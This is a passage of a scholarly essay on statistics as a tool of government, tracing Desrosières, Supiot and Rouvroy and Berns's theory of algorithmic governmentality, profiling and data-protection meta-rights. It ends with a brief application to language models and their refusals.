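In *La statistique, outil de gouvernement et outil de preuve* (2008), Desrosières questions the word "measure". He argues that one can measure the Eiffel Tower because it already has a height, but that nobody could measure intelligence or public opinion in this way until people had agreed, through IQ tests and opinion polls, on what to count as the same thing. In his view, this doesn't make statistics false, but it does mean that critics can reopen the agreement.

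Statistics can also help people reach better agreements. Desrosières thinks that comparing people is a political act, because it puts them on a common scale. In some societies it was inconceivable to compare slaves with free people, or women with men, and those who began to do so prepared the way for abolition and votes for women. This is a serious difficulty for Berns, because it shows that quantification can start an argument, while nearly all his examples show it ending one. In *Quantifier pour transformer*, Benbouzid takes a lesson from Desrosières's last book: one should criticise how the world is quantified, then requantify it to change it.

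Bruno, Didier and the artist Julien Prévieux call this "statactivism" in a 2014 collection that Pilmis also reviews. When French governments advertised how many undocumented migrants they had expelled, one contributor calculated that the expulsions cost an average of €26,000 a person. Other activists built a barometer of inequality and poverty, the BIP 40. It drew criticism, but according to one of the contributors, it spurred the national statistics office to publish an indicator of job quality and helped create an official working group on inequality in 2005.

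Doing this takes resources. In the official discussions on inequality, one participant thought that only a national union with a branch inside the statistics office could speak both as activist and as statistician. Pilmis also doubts that everything the two books count as resistance really is resistance. Police officers who reclassify incidents to hit their targets are outwitting their superiors, but they are also treating the indicator as the only thing that matters.

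Desrosières was less confident about rankings. He observed that after some refusal and controversy they become unavoidable, as happened with the Shanghai ranking of universities. Those ranked may criticise the criteria, but they seem unable to challenge the ranking's existence. This is close to Berns's view. De Becker compares the two and asks whether the apparent self-evidence of statistical norms might erase their basis in convention. "Hide" would be more accurate than "erase", since people did reopen the calculation of unemployment and GDP. Berns and Desrosières were on good terms, and Rouvroy and Berns dedicated their article *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* to Desrosières's memory and thanked him for his suggestions.

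### Law against numbers

The jurist Alain Supiot describes a similar change in *La Gouvernance par les nombres* (2015), but he defends the law. According to Fayolle, in *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique ?*, Supiot holds that law institutes values of justice that no calculation of interests could supply, and that the state must stand above private contracts as a guarantor. He therefore thinks that somebody must institute order, whereas Berns regards sovereign law as one way of governing among others, with a doubtful assumption of its own. Supiot also writes of a market of norms, but in his market national laws compete, and mobile companies and people can choose among them.

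Berns and Supiot differ most over what to do. Berns thinks a norm fused with reality makes resistance almost schizophrenic, and he ends *Rendre la révolte impossible* by recommending that we cultivate "heterotopias", Foucault's word for places that run on different rules from the society around them. Where a figure has the force of a norm, Supiot would give opposing parties a legal right to contest how officials produce and interpret it, as they would in court. His proposal is much more definite than Berns's, and it would restore some of what Berns says people have lost.

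Fayolle, who defends the statisticians, thinks that Supiot blames numbers for too much. French and European law already protects the independence of public statisticians, and outsiders take part in some of the bodies that discuss their categories. Fayolle also says that somebody has to take a step that isn't statistical to turn a frequency into a norm. Christianity may be the most common religious affiliation in France, but this gives it no precedence over the country's secular laws. Berns could agree, since his complaint is that people take this step without noticing. If a statistician reports that 85 of 100 drivers stay at or below 58, someone else still has to make 58 the limit, and under Supiot's rule that person would have to defend it to the people waiting to cross the road.

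## How does the book bear on government by algorithms?

In 2009, the year the book came out, Berns was already writing with Antoinette Rouvroy about norms that nobody seems to have set. Rouvroy is a legal scholar at the University of Namur who specialises in computing and law. Together they developed the theory of algorithmic governmentality, meaning government through mass data collection, automated correlation and profiling.

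### Who contributed what

Rouvroy and Berns cite the book twice in *Le corps statistique* (2009), once for the sixteenth-century debate about whether a census would be tyrannical and once, pointing to its first chapter, for the idea of governing from the real. *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010) repeats the first reference almost word for word. In their 2013 article, they say that algorithms complete the tendency the book described.

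They also reuse the book's argument about harmlessness, including Graunt's hope for an honest and harmless politics. In 2009, however, they think William Petty, another early student of population, more than likely wrote the passage expressing that hope.

The introduction to *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler 2015), the transcript of a debate between Rouvroy and the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, credits her with the name "algorithmic governmentality". The term already appears in the joint article of 2009. Her earlier work dealt with genetics, privacy and the right to be forgotten. She had criticised treating a person's genome as a "memory of the future", and the joint articles apply the same phrase to databases. This suggests that Berns supplied much of the account of how a norm gains authority by seeming to describe, and Rouvroy much of the account of how data processing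 affects people and the law, but this is only a guess because they signed the articles together.

### From a trace to a price

Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages, which in practice run together. In the first, companies, governments and scientists collect and store data by default, often before they know what they will use it for. People leave this data behind, which is not quite the same as giving it or having it stolen. Each item, such as a record of a purchase or journey, is trivial and cut off from its context, so few people mind leaving it. The data also seems free of deceit, because nobody meant anything by it.

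The second stage is data mining, in which software searches the data for correlations. Traditional statisticians started with a hypothesis and tested it, but in data mining the hypotheses come out of the data. The correlations predict behaviour without explaining it. Rouvroy and Berns do not object to correlations as such, but they think politics partly consists in refusing to act on them alone. Their example is insurance. If insurers could adjust every premium to the customer's exact risk, each customer would pay for his own misfortunes, and insurance would lose its purpose, which is to share them.

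The third stage is profiling. Anyone who shows some of the traits in a profile gets the predictions attached to it, whatever else may be true of him. A company or an authority then acts on his surroundings, for example by changing what it offers him, what it charges or what it gives him access to. Rouvroy and Berns imagine a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days. The price is €180. He finds nothing better elsewhere, and when he returns half an hour later, it is €230. The airline's software has classed him as a "captive traveller" who will pay more, and the rise alarms him into buying quickly. If he tries from another computer, the price is €180.

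They made up the prices and don't document an airline doing this. The example explains the mechanism well, but it seems to conflict with their claim that this kind of government has no purpose, since the airline wants another €50. In 2009 they answered that the practices originally have no purpose and that people can then put them to any use, including emancipatory ones. That is true of the data collection at most, and even there an airline probably logs searches to sell tickets.

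Rouvroy and Berns also point out that such systems can hardly fail by the standards of the people who run them. Suppose that 100 passengers in a million are dangerous, and that a profile picks out 99 per cent of them and, wrongly, 1 per cent of everybody else. Guards will stop 99 dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones. According to Rouvroy and Berns, those who run the checks don't see the 9,999 as failures, because their aim is to miss nobody dangerous, though the 9,999 may disagree. Someone stopped at an airport knows that something has happened to him and can complain, while the traveller to Pisa may never find out. So whether this kind of government is as painless as Berns says depends a good deal on what people use the profile for.

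### Relations instead of people

In 2013, Rouvroy and Berns argued that the object of government by algorithms is relations and no longer individuals. They use "relation" to mean only an operation that links *a* to *b* and can ignore what lies behind either. A bank card can illustrate this.

A record that a card paid for a train ticket at 23:10 is a relation in this sense. A correlation between late-night purchases and missed payments links many such records, so it is a relation between relations. When a lender then offers the cardholder a worse rate, it alters one relation by reference to all the others, and nobody has to form an opinion of the cardholder.

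A profile therefore consists of fragments smaller than a person, drawn from a great many people. Rouvroy and Berns borrow the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's word "dividual" for the unit that interests those who govern this way. In their view, the main danger is that each of us has a "statistical double" with which we have no real relationship, and that others can act on us using the double alone. They are less concerned that somebody takes what is ours.

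This might seem liberating, because data miners don't need an average and seem to put everyone on the same footing, "the businessman and the cleaning lady, the Sikh and the Icelander". Adolphe Quetelet, the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician who developed the theory of the "average man", had treated him as an ideal as well as a description. Data mining also recalls some philosophers' hopes. Gilbert Simondon held that relations come before individuals and shape them. Deleuze and Félix Guattari proposed the "rhizome", a network without a centre or ranks, as a way to resist hierarchy.

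Rouvroy and Berns think the resemblance is superficial. For Simondon, something new arises only where things fail to match, as we see depth because our two eyes receive different images. A profiling system turns every mismatch into more data and a better model. They worry that all of a person's profiles refer back to that person, so these relations involve nobody else. They also worry that offers reach people before they have formed a desire for what is offered, and that the effort aims to exclude whatever nobody predicted. People may escape the old hierarchies, but Rouvroy and Berns don't consider that freedom in the strong sense. They want to protect "the common", a space in which people have to address one another because they differ.

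The worry about desire is the most convincing, and the airline example supports it. The worry about other people is weaker. In the debate with Stiegler, Rouvroy says that a reader who gets recommendations based on other customers' purchases belongs to a community he has no chance of meeting. That is true of a bookshop, but the operator of a dating site uses profiles to introduce strangers. As for the unpredicted, a system that records a surprise afterwards hasn't prevented it. Rouvroy partly accepts this, since she also says that human life resists excessive organisation, and that the belief that everything can be predicted is part of the ideology of big data.

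### The censor, the average and the profile

Berns tells Ouishare that every form of government produces a type of individual. Confession produced people who question their desires, law produced people who think of themselves as equals, and statistics produced people who think they are average and need protection and insurance. Algorithms have so far done very little of this, so Berns concludes that we are "not yet, at this stage, subjects of algorithmic governmentality."

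Bodin's censor isn't on this list, but he can be compared with the two later forms.

| | The censor | Statistics of the average | The profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is seen | Named heads of household, who declare themselves to an official | A population, in which each person is one case | Anyone who leaves traces, often without a name |
| What is known | Age, trade, wealth and way of life | Frequencies and averages | Correlations, and the traits or acts they predict |
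| How conduct changes | Through shame, fear of losing rank, and the expectation of another census | Through comparison with the norm, and through insurance and other protection | Through changes to offers, prices, access and surroundings |
| What kind of subject results | Someone who examines his life because he must account for it | Someone who thinks of himself as average, or resists the average | Hardly any, according to Berns |

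The censor's column fits awkwardly with the book's argument. Berns treats the census as the beginning of statistics, but a citizen preparing his declaration is more like a penitent than like someone who thinks he is average. The biggest change in how people see themselves may therefore have come with the shift from the census to the average, long before computers.

The censor relied on people knowing and judging themselves, and Rouvroy and Berns at first tried to preserve this in their joint articles. In 2009 they argued that statistical government had always escaped the charge of tyranny because it worked through the self-control and common sense of the governed. They then asked whether people could be reflexive without intending anything, and answered that people's behaviour continually feeds back into the norms that govern them. But a system can have feedback without being capable of shame,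 as a thermostat does. By 2013 they had more or less given up this idea, and wrote that algorithmic governmentality "bypasses and avoids" reflective human subjects. This description is more plausible, but it removes the psychological mechanism that connected the profile to the censor.

Rouvroy and Berns also changed their minds about Foucault. In 2010 they called the new power "incommensurable" with the arts of governing he had described, including reason of state and liberalism. If so, it is hard to see how a proposal from the age of reason of state could be its ancestor. In 2013 they wrote that the new power corresponds fairly well to Foucault's idea of security, and they looked for new breaks within that model. They added in a note that a longer history might make law look like the exception, and that a person profiled by algorithms may resemble the sinner in the confessional more than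 the citizen before a court.

The later position fits the book better. The main continuity from Bodin to the profile is a way of justifying power. In 2010 Rouvroy and Berns listed the argument that honest people have nothing to hide among the reasons people put up with mass data collection. The techniques have much less in common.

### Somebody still sorts the data

The best objection to the theory is that people make choices at every stage of data processing. Rouvroy and Berns mention the tax authorities' profiles of fraudsters, for example, but somebody has to decide what counts as fraud before any software can look for it. If the software learns from past cases, it learns from the people whom inspectors chose to investigate. The profile may then reproduce the inspectors' habits, and it certainly hasn't emerged from reality without a hypothesis.

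Rouvroy and Berns anticipated this objection. In a note to the 2013 article, they say that machines always carry their designers' expectations and views of the world. Rouvroy told Stiegler's seminar that data scientists do sophisticated work to clean and sort even "raw" data, and she distinguished this work from the ideology of big data. Rouvroy and Berns can therefore reply as Berns does about norms in general, that their power comes from seeming objective, whether or not they are.

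This reply works, but it means giving up the 2013 article's further claim that data mining no longer rests on any convention, which is more than a claim about appearances. In 2018, Berns and Frémineur come closer to the objectors. They accept Desrosières's point that people manufacture data by convention, and complain that nobody ever opens these conventions to debate. They add that the same statistical techniques can expose discrimination. If that is right, critics can investigate the conventions and question the people who use them, and resistance is much less hopeless than Berns had suggested.

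Rouvroy's own example of a judge shows how the deference works. Software recommends whether to release a prisoner, based on profiles of people who reoffended. A judge who ignores the recommendation takes personal responsibility if the prisoner commits another crime, so following it is very tempting. The software bypasses the prisoner's account of himself, as the theory predicts. But it also influences the judge through the fear of blame, much as the censor influenced a Roman senator, and a theory concerned only with the person profiled leaves out this influence.

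Berns and Frémineur also restate the problem using Jacques Derrida, who argued that people can understand a sign only because they can repeat it in new contexts, and that each repetition changes it a little. Data processing also lifts traces out of their contexts, but those who rely on it treat the result as a perfect copy. Berns and Frémineur object to treating correlations as sufficient. In *Not Individuals, Relations* (2018), Berns applies this to transparency, arguing that its new objects are relations, but only once they have become fixed statuses that a machine can repeat. To take an example that isn't his, two online friends may quarrel, make up and drift apart while the website goes on listing them as friends.

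### Consent, privacy and collective control

If profiling bypasses people, laws that protect individuals may miss it. European data protection law requires data collection to be necessary and proportionate to a declared purpose. In 2009 Rouvroy and Berns argued that collectors with no set purpose avoid this test. A lawyer could answer that collecting personal data without a declared purpose breaches the law, and that the remedy is to enforce it. Rouvroy and Berns's stronger point is that the law covers data about identifiable people, while a company can build a profile from anonymous data and still use it to change what someone sees or pays.

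They proposed three "meta-rights", which they thought the law had always presupposed without stating. The first is a right to be forgotten, so that old traces don't determine a person's future. The second is a right to disobey. When a device makes an offence physically impossible, no case reaches a judge who could point out that the rule is unjust. They didn't rule out norms enforced this way, but wanted democratic guarantees about who makes them. The third is a right to give an account of oneself, including the reasons that might excuse an offence. In 2010 they added that political scrutiny should begin while engineers are still designing the technology, and noted that industrial companies led the European research projects that were developing it.

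Berns is sceptical of consent. He tells Ouishare that people accept or refuse cookies by reflex, because they don't understand the question, want the easiest option or see no problem. Neither answer makes them active subjects, and tracking goes on anyway. He is equally sceptical of privacy when people treat it as a natural possession, which they defend while constantly exposing it. Privacy interests him only when it leads people to care collectively about what happens to their data.

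Berns wants people to ask together how others use their data and for what purpose. He says the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, could have started such discussions in companies and universities if they hadn't rushed to outsource compliance. The suggestion is sensible, but he doesn't say who would make the decisions or how they would bind a company like Google.

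It also runs into a difficulty that he and Rouvroy raised in 2010. They wrote that collective action against profiling becomes unthinkable because profiles don't match any group that people recognise, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. People profiled as "captive travellers", for example, don't know that they are, so they are unlikely to organise. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2024), in *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, examine this problem in digital border controls and argue that algorithmic governmentality is changing how people relate to one another and form collectives. Berns's examples suggest a partial solution, since the staff of a university already know one another and can discuss its data without first discovering which profiles they share.

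### Systems that answer in words

Rouvroy and Berns wrote mostly about systems that people don't converse with. In 2009 they expected language and debate to play a smaller part in making norms, because computers turn words, sounds and images into data points. People now ask language models such as ChatGPT questions and get answers in sentences.

In *Digital Governmentality*, Lagdameo (2025) extends Foucault's analysis of power to these models, arguing that they produce new modes of subjectivation through prediction and interface design, and that they help determine what counts as true or relevant. This conflicts with Berns's remark that we are not yet subjects of algorithmic governmentality. Lagdameo's view is plausible, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe his situation in words, much as a penitent did. It is less certain that he reflects on it, since he may accept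 the answer as automatically as he accepts cookies.

Democracies under the rule of law depend on a relationship between citizens and institutions that runs through texts. Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, considers the disruption of this relationship by language models a deeper threat than misinformation. Becker's argument centres on the figure of the author, which brings it close to Berns's complaint about norms that nobody appears to have decided. The similarity is limited, because Berns had in mind norms that nobody puts into words, whereas language models can produce any amount of text.

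These models fit the first two stages of the theory fairly well. Developers gather text that people wrote for other purposes, and training extracts regularities from it. The models fit the third stage less well, because developers also deliberately train them to answer some requests and refuse others. A refusal in plain words makes the norm visible, so users know they have met a rule and can object to it, ask who made it, or try to get around it.
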